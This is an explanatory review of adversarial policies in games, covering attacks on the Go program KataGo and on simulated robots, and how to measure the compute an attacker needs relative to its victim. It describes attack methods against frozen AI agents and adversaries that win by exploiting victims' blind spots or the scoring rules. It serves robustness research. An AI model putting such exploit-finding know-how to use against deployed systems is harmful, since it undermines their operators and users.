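# Compute ratios between adversarial policies and the superhuman agents they defeat

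## How one game-playing AI is trained to beat another

An adversarial policy is a game-playing strategy that a computer program learns in order to beat one particular opponent. Researchers call the program the adversary and its opponent the victim, which is often a much better player. In the best-known example, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary to play the board game Go against KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program and plays well above the level of the best human professionals. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, and its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. It plays Go badly against other opponents, and a team member who was a novice at the game beat it. Over a month and some 2,300 games on the public Go server KGS, it earned a rank of about 17 kyu,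 which is a novice's grade.

The amateur beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats the amateur, so the three can't be ranked on a single scale of playing strength. Game theorists call such a relationship non-transitive, and rock-paper-scissors is a familiar example. Wang and colleagues treat it as the sign of a real exploit. Someone might find a way to train a stronger all-round Go player with less compute, and that player would also beat KataGo, but its wins would not reveal a weakness peculiar to KataGo. An adversary can learn to beat KataGo with so little compute because of how each of the two programs learns.

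### Policies, rewards and self-play

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation in a game or, more often, gives each possible action a probability. Reinforcement learning finds good policies by trial and error. The program acts, the game returns a number called the reward, and training adjusts the program to favor actions that brought more reward. In two-player board games, the usual reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end (Plaat, 2026, *Learning to Play*). These games are zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss.

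A reward like this is sparse. A game of Go can run past 200 moves but yields only one number, and it is impossible to tell from that number which moves earned it, so a learner needs a great many games. An adversary also gets the same +1 whether it wins by a trick or by good play.

Strong game programs mostly learn by self-play, which means playing against current or past copies of themselves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that started from random moves, with no knowledge of Go beyond the rules, and was superhuman after 21 million games. Self-play is appealing because the opponent is always about as good as the learner.

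Self-play can also remove weaknesses. If one copy of the program finds a trick that beats the other, the losing side gets a run of −1 rewards and training corrects the fault. Wang and colleagues accept this for exploits that are easy to find, and they note that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real training runs stop well short of that ideal, and they correct only the faults that one of the program's similar copies happens to exploit.

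### Why freezing the victim makes the problem easier

When two programs learn at the same time, a move that once worked may later fail because the opponent has changed. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, argues that treating the other players as part of the environment is correct when their policies are frozen but not when everyone is learning.

An attacker can choose to train against a frozen victim, whose policy stays fixed. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) sets out the reduction that most later attacks rely on. It starts with a two-player Markov game, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a reward for each player, and a transition rule T. T gives the probability of each possible next state s′, given the current state s, the adversary's action a and the victim's action b. The adversary cannot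 solve this game as it stands because the victim chooses b.

Now hold the victim's policy π fixed. In state s the victim plays b with probability π(b | s), and that number will be the same tomorrow. The adversary can therefore average over the victim's replies:

T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ over b of π(b | s) × T(s′ | s, a, b)

The left-hand side no longer contains the victim's action, and the reward can be averaged in the same way. The result is a Markov decision process, the standard single-agent problem of reinforcement learning, in which one agent acts and the probabilities of each outcome are fixed. The victim's behaviour is now part of the environment, like friction in a simulated robot's joints, so any single-agent algorithm can be applied.

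Rock-paper-scissors shows the advantage of training against a fixed opponent. Suppose the victim plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, paper earns an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25 per game against it, rock earns 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and scissors earns 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. The best response, meaning the policy with the highest average reward against this fixed opponent, is to play paper every time. A learner can discover that in a few hundred games, but anyone who notices the pattern can play scissors and win every game. The adversary in Go is in a similar position because its training rewards it for beating one opponent and does not penalise it for losing to others.

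A program trained against another can also be small. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes a test of Solly, a self-play program for the bluffing game *Liar's Poker*. A second program trains against one frozen version of Solly, and a compact network is enough for it because a fixed opponent is a simpler problem than one that keeps changing.

The formula assumes that the adversary can see everything the victim's choice depends on. This assumption fails if the victim secretly draws one of several policies before each game, which makes the adversary's problem partially observable. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) avoids this difficulty by assuming that players remember the whole game so far. Victims with an internal memory raise a similar difficulty, and the victims had such memory in all but one of the robot games that Gleave and colleagues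 studied.

A second complication is that the attacker does not know T′, even when the rules of the game are public. The rules of Go determine what happens after any pair of moves, but not which move the victim will choose. The adversary has to learn that by playing, so attacks require games against the victim. The game also remains large after the reduction. Go has roughly 10^172 possible states, far too many to compute an exact best response, so attackers settle for a policy that wins often.

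Gleave and colleagues argue that a frozen victim is realistic because developers commonly deploy trained models with fixed weights and, in safety-critical systems, freeze a validated model so that retraining doesn't introduce new faults. If the victim kept learning during the attack, the adversary would again have to train against a changing opponent.

### The rules of Go that matter here

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones don't move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and one in the corner has two. When a player fills the last liberty of an enemy group, the whole group is captured and comes off the board, even if it has 60 stones.

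A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each player then gets one point for every intersection their stones occupy and every empty intersection that only their stones surround. White receives a few extra points for moving second (6.5 in the matches of Wang and colleagues). An empty region that touches stones of both colours counts for neither side.

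Human Go players usually end the game early, agree which stones are "dead" (impossible for their owner to save), and remove those before counting. Go programs generally train under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which count the board as it stands, so a player can lose the empty points in a region because of a few stray enemy stones, even where a human referee would award that player the region. The version that Wang and colleagues used first removes enemy stones from areas that an algorithm can prove safe, then counts the board as it stands.

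### How a Go program picks a move

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, a program modelled on AlphaZero. Like AlphaZero, it relies on a neural network that takes in a board position and produces two main outputs. The policy head gives a probability to each of the 362 possible moves (361 points and the pass). The value head estimates how the game will end, on a scale from certain loss to certain win.

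The program could simply play the policy head's favourite move. Usually it searches first, by a method called Monte Carlo tree search. Starting from the current position, it follows a line of play until it reaches a position that it has not yet examined, runs the network there, adds the position to a growing tree, and goes back to the start. At each step down the tree KataGo follows the move c with the highest score:

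V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + n(c))

V(c) is the average value of the positions examined so far after that move, P(c) is the probability the policy head assigns to it, n(c) is the number of times the search has already tried it, and N is the total number of tries across all the alternatives. The first term favours moves with a high average value, and the second favours moves that the policy head rates as probable and the search has rarely tried.

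Suppose N is 100. Move A has V = 0.20, P = 0.5 and 80 trips, so its score is about 0.27. Move B looks worse, with V = 0.10 and P = 0.1, but it has had only 4 trips, so its score is 0.32 and the next trip goes to B. A move to which the policy head gives a probability near zero gets almost no bonus for being rarely tried, and a modest search may never look at it. Search therefore corrects many of the network's errors but still misses some good moves that the network overlooks.

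Each trip is one visit, and the number of visits per move is the standard measure of how much a Go program searches. At the end, the program generally plays the move with the most visits. With one visit, it does no search and uses only the policy head. Wang and colleagues estimate that the KataGo network they attacked plays like a weak professional at one visit and is superhuman beyond about 128. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the superhuman threshold at 64 visits for later networks. These estimates are extrapolated from matches between programs and assume that strength is transitive, which is not true when adversaries are involved. They are probably close enough for play against ordinary opponents.

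The network also learns from its searches. After each self-play game, training shifts the policy head toward the moves that the search visited most and the value head toward the actual result. The improved network makes later searches stronger, and those searches provide better training targets. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for every move of its training games.

### Turning self-play against a victim, and the access it takes

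To train an adversary, Wang and colleagues kept most of this procedure but replaced the opponent with a frozen copy of the victim, a method they call victim-play. The adversary learns only from its own moves, since learning from the victim's moves would teach it to imitate the victim. They also changed the search so that it uses the victim's network on the victim's turns. A self-play program predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, which is reasonable when the opponent is a copy of itself, but the adversary's opponent is a different program.

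That step requires more access than an ordinary opponent has. Three levels recur in this research:

- **Black-box:** the attacker sees only the actions that the victim takes in play. Gleave and colleagues worked at this level, with no limit on the number of games.
- **Gray-box:** the attacker can also run the victim's network on any position, without seeing its weights (the numbers that training has set) or computing gradients through it. Both Go studies assume this.
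- **White-box:** the attacker has the weights and everything that follows from them.

Anyone who can run a copy of a program on their own machine has at least gray-box access to it. KataGo's weights are public, but Wang and colleagues chose not to use them. They started their adversary from random weights, partly because copying KataGo's would have broken their own rule and partly because a random start encourages the adversary to look for weaknesses rather than slowly get better at the game in general.

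### Units of cost

Researchers use several units to compare the adversary's training with the victim's. Gleave and colleagues count timesteps. A timestep is one tick of the simulated game, in which each agent acts once. Timesteps are easy to log and do not depend on hardware, but they do not measure how much computation goes into each action. This omission matters little when both agents run similar networks without search.

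In Go, it matters a great deal whether training is measured in games or in computation. A count of games treats a game played at one visit per move the same as one played at 4,096, although the second takes the searching player thousands of times as much computation. The adversary trained with 14% of KataGo's training computation used less than 2% as many games, because late in training it faced a victim that searched heavily.

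The Go studies therefore report compute in V100 GPU-days, the number of Nvidia V100 graphics chips multiplied by the days they ran. Wu's first full KataGo run used about 27 V100s for 19 days, or 513 V100 GPU-days. To convert work done on other chips, Wang and colleagues timed how fast each type generated games. By their figures, a day on the larger-memory A100 equals about 3.2 days on a V100.

Floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps inside a network, are the most basic unit of compute and the least tied to hardware. One pass through the small network that the Go adversaries use takes about 0.7 billion of them, and one pass through the large KataGo network takes about 33 billion, nearly 50 times as many. Few studies record the total for a whole training run, so GPU-days remain the unit used in practice.

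None of these units measures how strong a program is. Wu's 513 GPU-days produced a version of KataGo stronger than ELF OpenGo, an earlier Facebook program that had used 2,000 V100s for about two weeks, or roughly 50 times as many GPU-days. If an adversary used the same amount of compute against each program, the ratio of its compute to its victim's would be about 50 times smaller for ELF OpenGo, the weaker program.

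## Defining the compute ratio and what theory says about it

Game theorists usually measure a policy's weakness by its exploitability, the gap between its average result against the worst possible opponent and the result perfect play would guarantee. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) points out that this measure can't separate a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play from a program that resigns every game. An opponent who knows that line beats both every time, so both get the worst possible score. The paper proposes looking at how much training an opponent needs before it can win. Tseng and colleagues have since formally defined a measure of this kind.

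### Training-compute-robustness

A victim's p-level training-compute-robustness is the smallest amount of compute that can train an adversary to beat it in at least a fraction 1 − p of their games. The victim spends a fixed amount of computation, I, on each move, and the adversary may spend no more than I on each of its own. The adversary must win at least 90% of the games at the 10% level and at least half at the 50% level.

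The relative training-compute-robustness is this amount divided by the compute used to train the victim. The compute ratio of a real attack is an estimate of this number.

Suppose a victim cost 1,000 GPU-days to train, and attackers train three adversaries against it:

| Adversary | Training cost (GPU-days) | Games won | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60% | 4% |
| B | 100 | 92% | 10% |
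| C | 300 | 97% | 30% |

Adversary A shows that the victim's relative robustness at the 50% level is at most 4%. At the 10% level, only B and C win often enough, so the best available upper bound is 10%. At the 5% level, it is 30%. A compute ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the corresponding win rate.

The limit on computation per move stops an attacker from winning with a barely trained program that searches far longer than the victim. In the Go studies, adversaries normally search 600 visits per move. Tseng and colleagues estimate that about half of those visits use the victim's large network and the rest use the adversary's small one, so an adversary's move takes about as much computation as 300 of the victim's visits. This is within the limit against a victim set to 512 visits but far over it against a victim that plays without search, so a high win rate against a victim without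 search doesn't satisfy the definition.

### Why experiments give only upper bounds

The definition takes the minimum compute over every possible way of training an adversary, and nobody can try them all. The compute used in a successful run is an upper bound on that minimum. Failed runs provide almost no evidence about it, because another method might have worked.

Timbers and colleagues trained exploiters against several saved versions of a chess program modelled on AlphaZero. The exploiters could beat the version from 50,000 training batches, but not those from 100,000 or more. They think the later attacks failed because the exploiter never won a game at the start and so had no reward to learn from. If so, the failure reflects a problem with the attack as much as the victim's strength, though the later versions may well be harder to beat.

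Attacks on Go programs can also stall for a long time and then succeed. The adversary that beat KataGo made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against heavy search. If its developers had stopped during that period, they would have had no attack to report and no reason to think one was close.

The relative robustness at the 50% level cannot exceed 1, because an attacker who repeats the victim's training gets an equally good player for the same compute, and two equal players who alternate colours each win half their games. An attacker with white-box access can copy the victim's weights and win half the games without any training, so with that access the relative robustness at the 50% level is zero, regardless of the victim's strength.

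Neither argument applies at the 10% level, because a copy of the victim wins only half its games against the victim and the attacker needs to win 90%. At that level the ratio can be above 1, and if the victim is good enough, there may be no adversary that wins 90% of games, however much compute it uses.

### Telling an exploit from a better player

The definition counts any program that wins often enough, however it wins. Wu's first full KataGo run outplayed ELF OpenGo using about a fiftieth of the GPU-days, so ELF OpenGo's relative robustness at the 50% level is at most about 2%, even though KataGo won by being the better all-round player.

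Wang and colleagues distinguish an adversarial policy from a better all-round player by testing for non-transitivity. An adversary passes the test if it beats the victim but loses to some third player whom the victim beats, as it does to amateurs in Go. A better all-round player fails because it also beats the players whom the victim beats.

The third player should be an ordinary one. If it were a specialist trained to beat the adversary, even a strong all-round player might qualify as an adversary by losing to it. Wang and colleagues also track how much compute the adversary uses for training and search, which rules out the trivial "attack" of training KataGo for longer than the victim or letting it search deeper.

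The test has a yes-or-no result and does not change the ratio. A ratio of 2% can come from an exploit or from six months of progress in training methods, and only the exploit is evidence of the victim's weaknesses.

### What equilibrium theory predicts

At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. In a zero-sum game where the players swap sides, a player who follows an equilibrium policy at least breaks even on average against every opponent. If a draw counts as half a win, no adversary can average more than 50% against this player, however much compute it uses. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy plays each move with probability one third, and every opponent breaks even against it on average.

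Nobody can compute such a policy for full-size Go. Wang and colleagues conclude that KataGo must have weaknesses and that the open question is how hard they are to find. If a program always answers the same position with the same move, an opponent who knows one line of play that beats it can repeat that line in every game. But finding such a line may take a great deal of compute. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) proves that finding the best response to a fixed opponent is computationally hard in general. The proof concerns the worst case, so a particular program may still take little compute to attack, though theory doesn't guarantee this.

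Fictitious play is one idealised form of self-play that converges to an equilibrium. Each new policy is a best response to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. In rock-paper-scissors, this average approaches a third of each move. A program that responds only to its latest copy instead goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, so its fourth policy is the same as its first, even though each policy beats the one before it.

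The guarantee depends on finding a true best response each time and on continuing for as many rounds as it takes. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* describes algorithms that come close to an equilibrium in nearly the theoretical minimum number of games, but that minimum grows with the number of states in the game, which is enormous for Go. For a program that stops far short of the equilibrium, the convergence proofs don't determine the ratio, which could be 0.1% or 1,000%.

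### How self-play can go in circles

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, study what happens when training doesn't have these guarantees. They prove that any two-player zero-sum game between trained agents splits into a transitive part, in which each agent has a rating and the higher rating wins, and a cyclic part, in which an agent's wins against some opponents balance its losses against others. For an adversary A and a victim V, with the result expressed as log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing), this gives

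log-odds that A beats V = f(A) − f(V) + c(A, V)

where f is the rating and c is the cyclic part. Suppose the victim's rating is 3 and the adversary's is 1. From ratings alone the log-odds are −2, and the adversary wins about 12% of games. If c(A, V) is 2.5, the log-odds rise to +0.5 and it wins about 62%, despite being the much weaker player overall.

Self-play works well when c is small, because an agent that beats the latest copy then has a higher rating. Balduzzi and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, the disc game. Each agent is a point on a disc, and agent v scores v₁w₂ − v₂w₁ against agent w, which is positive when v is less than half a turn clockwise from w. A self-play learner can always beat its current self by moving a little further clockwise, so it circles the disc indefinitely, and no agent it produces is better than the others at the same distance from the centre. In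 Colonel Blotto, a highly non-transitive game in which players divide limited resources between contests, methods that train a population of agents did much better than self-play.

Balduzzi and colleagues also warn that a cycle can go unnoticed until someone finds its missing member. Anyone who has seen only rock and paper play each other would conclude that paper is better. Similarly, a list of Go programs in which each one beats all those below it may look transitive because nobody has yet trained a program to beat the one at the top.

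This account makes a small compute ratio plausible. The adversary needs a large value of c against one opponent, and the compute required to find it need not depend on how much the victim used to raise its rating. The ratio might fall as victims train for longer. But the theorem applies to every game of this type and doesn't establish how large the cyclic part is among strong Go players.

### Whether the cycles fade among strong players

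Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that the amount of cycling among strategies becomes small near the best play. They picture the strategies of a game as an upright spinning top, where height is overall strength and width is the amount of cycling among strategies at that height. The top is widest at moderate strength and narrows towards the best play. It also narrows towards the worst play, since few strategies lose to everything.

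Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the wide part of the spinning top exists. For Go, they imagine two players who each fill their own half of the board in an order that encodes an identification number of about 1,000 bits. Both then look up which of them should win in a table agreed beforehand, and the other loses on purpose. The table can contain any pattern of results, so it can contain a cycle of 2^1000 strategies in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. All of these players are terrible at Go, so Czarnecki and colleagues place them well below the tip.

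The narrow tip is a hypothesis supported by experiments. For most of the games they studied, Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 agents, using search programs of varying depth and adding some that try to lose. They then found the equilibrium mixture of all the agents, set aside the agents in that mixture as a cluster, and repeated the process on the rest. The clusters were largest at middling strength and shrank towards the top. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same shape in more than 10,000 game records of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, with the most non-transitivity at middle ratings.

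If the hypothesis also holds for exploits, an adversary has to become nearly as good as its victim to win. The compute ratio for a superhuman program should then be close to 1, unless the attacker has better training methods, and a strong program should never lose to an opponent that amateurs beat. Wang and colleagues found such an opponent and present it as evidence against this prediction.

The experiments behind the spinning top hypothesis were poorly suited to finding adversarial policies. The sampled agents were either general players or players trying to lose, and none had trained against a particular strong opponent. The Go games used a 3-by-3 board, while the first successful adversary against KataGo beats it only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger. The clustering method can also group players whose ordinary skill differs widely. If the only three players are KataGo, an adversary that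 beats it, and an amateur who beats the adversary but loses to KataGo, the equilibrium mixture contains all three, so the method puts them in the same cluster.

Czarnecki and colleagues anticipate part of the problem. They note that a learning algorithm trained to beat certain opponents may find very weak strategies that beat them, and they give the exploiters from StarCraft training as an example. I expect the spinning top model to describe ordinary competition between good players fairly well, but to be a bad guide to how much compute a dedicated attacker will need.

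### Accounting choices that move a ratio

Theory doesn't settle the ratio, so it has to be calculated from measured compute, and there are several defensible ways to add that up. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with little compute to see whether a different type of neural network would resist the attack. Training this victim took 563 V100 GPU-days. Its adversary was a warm start, meaning that its training began from an existing adversary. The existing adversary had taken 2,223 GPU-days, and the further training took 409, so the ratio depends heavily on whether the earlier training is counted.

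The total ratio counts every stage of the adversary's training and comes to 467%. The added ratio counts only the latest stage and comes to 73%. An attacker who can download the earlier adversary pays the added cost, and one who starts from nothing pays the total. (The total can exceed 100% without breaking the bound at the 50% level, because this run was not the cheapest way to win half the games.)

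Even these compute figures are partly hypothetical. Tseng and colleagues ran both programs at needlessly high numerical precision for most of their training, and they report the compute they would have used without that mistake. Training actually took 1,247 GPU-days for the victim and 711 for the last stage of the adversary. Using these numbers lowers the total ratio from 467% to 235%.

Compute totals for adversaries usually exclude failed runs and discarded seeds. A seed is the number that sets a training run's random choices, and the same method can succeed with one seed and fail with another. If an attacker tries five seeds at 20 GPU-days each against a victim trained with 1,000 GPU-days, and one of them works, the ratio is 2% for the successful run and 10% for the whole effort. Tseng and colleagues once started an adversary from KataGo's weights and saw no improvement in 50 million training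 steps. The compute they list for their successful adversaries doesn't include that run.

Searches for good hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, raise the same issue. Timbers and colleagues ran repeated searches for their card and dice games, but none for chess and Go because each run took too much compute. Developers of victims also leave out the compute used for such searches. Tseng and colleagues tested ten mixtures of training data before hardening KataGo against attack, and the stated compute for the hardened program excludes those tests.

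The victim's training compute can also be uncertain. Wang and colleagues estimated that training the KataGo network they attacked took at least 15,881 GPU-days. Tseng and colleagues estimated 21,681 for the same network because they accounted for the heavier search in its later training games. The same adversary's compute ratio is therefore 14% by the first estimate and 10% by the second.

Much of the compute counted as training the adversary is spent running the victim. When the victim searches 4,096 visits per move, its network runs roughly 4,400 times for each pair of moves, including about 300 times inside the adversary's search. The adversary's own network also runs about 300 times, but each run needs a fiftieth as much arithmetic, so it accounts for well under 1% of the compute used to play the game. If someone else's servers run the victim, the attacker avoids supplying nearly all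 of that compute.

Measuring training in steps instead of compute can raise or lower the ratio. The Go studies record training steps, roughly one for each board position the network learns from. The first successful adversary against KataGo used about 5% as much training as its victim when measured in steps, but 10% by the later estimate of compute. The last adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained against their hardened program used 34% as much by steps and 26% by compute.

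## Experiments with simulated robots

The earliest measured ratio comes from games between simulated robots. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million timesteps against a victim that had trained for 680 to 1,360 million. The ratio is about 1.5% for the longest-trained victims (20/1,360) and 2.9% for the shortest-trained (20/680), which they summarise as less than 3%. That figure counts one training run per adversary, and the adversaries' success varies widely between games.

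### The games and the victims

The victims are the work of Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2018), who built the games for *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* and released the trained agents. The games run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each robot senses the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints, and the position of its opponent's joints. Gleave and colleagues attacked 11 victims in four games:

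- *You Shall Not Pass* (one victim): two humanoid robots start face to face. The runner, who is the victim, wins by reaching a finish line behind the blocker. Otherwise the blocker wins.
- *Kick and Defend* (three victims): a penalty shootout in which the victim takes the kick and the adversary keeps goal.
- *Sumo Humans* (three victims): two humanoids meet in a round arena, and a player wins by staying upright after the other has fallen.
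- *Sumo Ants* (four victims): the same contest between four-legged robots.

Bansal and colleagues trained the agents in pairs by self-play, with each agent facing randomly chosen old versions of its opponent. Gleave and colleagues describe the resulting victims as state of the art, but did not compare them with people. The victims were probably well below human level, because goalkeepers that moved at random or not at all won as many as 30% to 50% of the shootouts, and a competent human would rarely miss such a goal. A ratio measured on these victims is therefore weak evidence of how much compute it takes to beat a superhuman player.

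### Training and results

Gleave and colleagues trained the adversaries with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. The reward was sparse and penalised ties as well as losses. The victims had learned from a similar reward but also received more frequent feedback early in training. Training one adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores.

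In *You Shall Not Pass* the adversary never stands up. It drops to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched. The adversary won 86% of games, while a normal blocker won 47%. The adversary's win rate is high enough to put an upper limit on the runner's relative training-compute-robustness at the 50% level, but just short of the 90% needed for the 10% level. The goalkeeping adversaries in *Kick and Defend* don't stand up either, and they beat most of the kickers more often than normal goalkeepers did.

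In *Sumo Humans*, a player who falls loses at once, so the adversary kneels in the centre of the arena. The first victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the adversaries won only 62% and 45% of games, less than normal opponents did. Bansal and colleagues scored a game as a tie if a player fell before the opponent touched it. Gleave and colleagues gave the opponent the win instead, so some of the kneeling adversary's wins would probably have been ties under the original rule.

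The attack did poorly in *Sumo Ants*. Gleave and colleagues think this is because an adversary with an ant body controls less of the victim's observations, since 15 numbers describe the position of its joints, compared with 24 for a humanoid. The result fits that explanation, but a four-legged robot may also be harder to topple even when the adversary disrupts its behavior, and comparing two body types can't separate the two explanations.

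### The masking test

To find out how a robot lying on the ground could win, Gleave and colleagues blindfolded the victim. They replaced the adversary's position in the victim's input with fixed values typical of the start of a game, and changed nothing else. The blindfold raised the runner's win rate against the adversary from 14% to 99%. It handicapped the runner against a normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%.

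The adversary wins because seeing it leads the runner's network to choose bad actions. If it had been physically obstructing the runner, a blindfold would not have helped. The four agents form a cycle: the adversary beats the sighted runner, which narrowly beats the normal blocker, which beats the blindfolded runner, which beats the adversary. AIhub's *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020) calls this surprising, since professional footballers and sumo wrestlers reliably beat amateurs, and suggests that the cycle may explain why self-play left the victims vulnerable.

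Unfamiliar behavior alone rarely makes the victims lose. Gleave and colleagues tested opponents that moved at random or lay limp, and these won less than 1% of games in *You Shall Not Pass* and the sumo games. The researchers also recorded the activity inside the victims' networks and fitted a statistical model to the activity during normal games. Under this model, activity against the adversary was the least probable, but activity against the random opponent was nearly as improbable. The adversary's training had therefore found particular positions that make the victim fail.

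Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, repeated the test on adversaries they had trained using Gleave and colleagues' method. Blinding the victim raised its win rate from 48% to 97% in *You Shall Not Pass* and from 45% to 97% in *Kick and Defend*. In *Sumo Humans* it lowered the win rate from 34% to 12%, so the mechanism that the masking test revealed, though real, doesn't explain the adversaries' wins in that game.

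### What the 3% leaves out

Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries against each victim, using different seeds, and reported the win rate of the best one. They also chose some of the hyperparameters by a random search of 100 samples on two of the games. The paper doesn't say how long those search runs were, so the table below assumes that each ran for the full 20 million timesteps.

| Training counted | Timesteps (millions) | Compute ratio |
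|---|---|---|
| One run | 20 | 1.5–2.9% |
| Five seeds | 100 | 7.4–15% |
| Five seeds and one eleventh of the search | 282 | 21–41% |
| Five seeds and the whole search | 2,100 | 154–309% |

The third row divides the search equally among the 11 victims, and the last assigns all of it to an attacker with a single target. The last row's figure depends heavily on the assumed run length, and would fall to between 22% and 44% if the search runs lasted only 2 million timesteps each. The search also needs to be done only once, because later attackers can copy the published settings, and the victims' timesteps don't include any search that Bansal and colleagues did. For most purposes, one of the first two rows is the appropriate one to use.

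That choice depends on how much the seeds differ. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reran the attack on *You Shall Not Pass* with eight random seeds, and the average win rate settled just above 50%. They attribute the gap from the published 86% to the choice of seeds. The two results are compatible because the 86% is the best of five runs, not an average. But an attacker who wants to win 86% of games should expect to need several runs, which makes 7% to 15% a better estimate than 3%. A single typical run only raises the blocker's win rate from 47% to a little over 50%.

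Timesteps are an imperfect measure of compute, even for comparing programs that don't search, because the compute per timestep depends on how often training reuses the data. The adversaries' training went over each batch of 16,384 timesteps four times. If the victims' training made more or fewer passes, the ratio in compute would differ from the ratio in timesteps.

### Later attacks on the same games

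Three later attacks kept the frozen victims but changed the adversary's training signal. Wu and colleagues rewarded the adversary for altering the victim's behaviour as well as for winning. Their method trains two extra networks during the attack, one to imitate the victim and one to predict what the victim will see next. It uses them to estimate how much a change in the adversary's action would change the victim's next action. It also estimates how strongly the victim is responding to the adversary at each moment and weights the extra reward accordingly.

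In *You Shall Not Pass* this raised the average win rate from about 50% to about 60%. It also reached 50% after 11 million timesteps instead of the 20 million the older method needed, so the ratio for winning half the games falls to between 0.8% and 1.6%. The reduction in compute is smaller, because the timestep count excludes training the extra networks. When Wu and colleagues replaced the imitation network with the victim's real one, the win rate barely changed, so white-box access would have helped the attacker little.

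Because these games are not exactly zero-sum (in sumo, for example, a tie costs both players 1,000 points), Guo and colleagues trained the adversary to maximise the difference between its own reward and the victim's. This requires the attacker to know the victim's reward. Each adversary trained for 35 million timesteps, or 2.6% to 5.1% of the number its victim trained for. Their method took about 1.4 times as long as Gleave and colleagues' on the same machine, and adjusting for that raises the range to roughly 3.6% to 7.2%.

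With this extra compute, the average win rate rose by 8 percentage points in *Kick and Defend*, 24 in *You Shall Not Pass* and 15 in *Sumo Humans*. The gain was larger in the video game StarCraft II. Where a game had several victims, Guo and colleagues attacked the one most resistant to the older method, so their win rates are not directly comparable with the original ones.

In *Sumo Ants*, the adversary learned to throw itself out of the arena before the victim could touch it, which counts as a tie. It avoided defeat in about 88% of games. Blinding the victim made no difference, because the adversary was exploiting the rules and would have done much the same against any opponent.

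Guo and colleagues also trained weaker victims with less self-play. These victims won 18% of their games against the original ones. An adversary trained against the weaker runner beat it in 93% of games, and beat the original runner in 77% without further training. An attacker may therefore not need to train against the real victim. Guo and colleagues don't report how much less training the weaker victims had, so the experiment can't show how the compute ratio changes as a victim trains for longer.

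In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) trained an imitator network to copy the victim while the adversary trained, and added the network's prediction of the victim's next action to the adversary's input. In the enhanced version, the imitator is also trained to make the adversary lose, so the adversary practises against a slightly tougher opponent than the real victim. The adversary trained for 35 million timesteps on one GPU, and the victims, according to the paper, for about a billion timesteps on four GPUs. The adversary therefore used about 3.5% as many timesteps as the victims. This ratio can't be converted to GPU-days without knowing how long the four GPUs ran.

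The comparison covers 1,000 games for each attack. The table gives the percentage of games each opponent won and, in brackets, the percentage it won or tied.

| Game | Normal opponent | Gleave and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Bui and colleagues (enhanced) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kick and Defend* | 28 (29) | 48 (49) | 80 (80) | 89 (90) |
| *You Shall Not Pass* | 38 (38) | 56 (56) | 68 (68) | 67 (67) |
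| *Sumo Humans* | 7 (7) | 22 (61) | 36 (77) | 72 (87) |
| *Sumo Ants* | 39 (56) | 10 (41) | 2 (81) | 3 (80) |

Better methods raised the win rate far more than longer training probably did, since Gleave and colleagues saw diminishing returns by 20 million timesteps. The biggest improvement is in *Sumo Humans*, where the newest adversary settles on both knees and dodges the victim's charges. That sounds more like competent defensive sumo than a way to confuse the victim. The adversary also relies heavily on its forecast. When Bui and colleagues hid the victim from it, it still won 66% of games, while Guo and colleagues' adversary dropped from 36% to 1%.

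No known attack works well in *Sumo Ants*. If a tie counts as half a win, the two newer adversaries score 41.5%, and the normal opponent scores 47.5%. A compute ratio for this game would therefore compare the victim's training compute with that of an adversary that does worse than a normal opponent.

### Retraining the victim

The obvious defence is to train the victim against the adversary that beat it. Gleave and colleagues did this for the runner in *You Shall Not Pass*, and the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to around 10%. A runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against normal opponents. A runner trained against both did better, but the normal blocker's win rate against it still rose from 48% to 57%.

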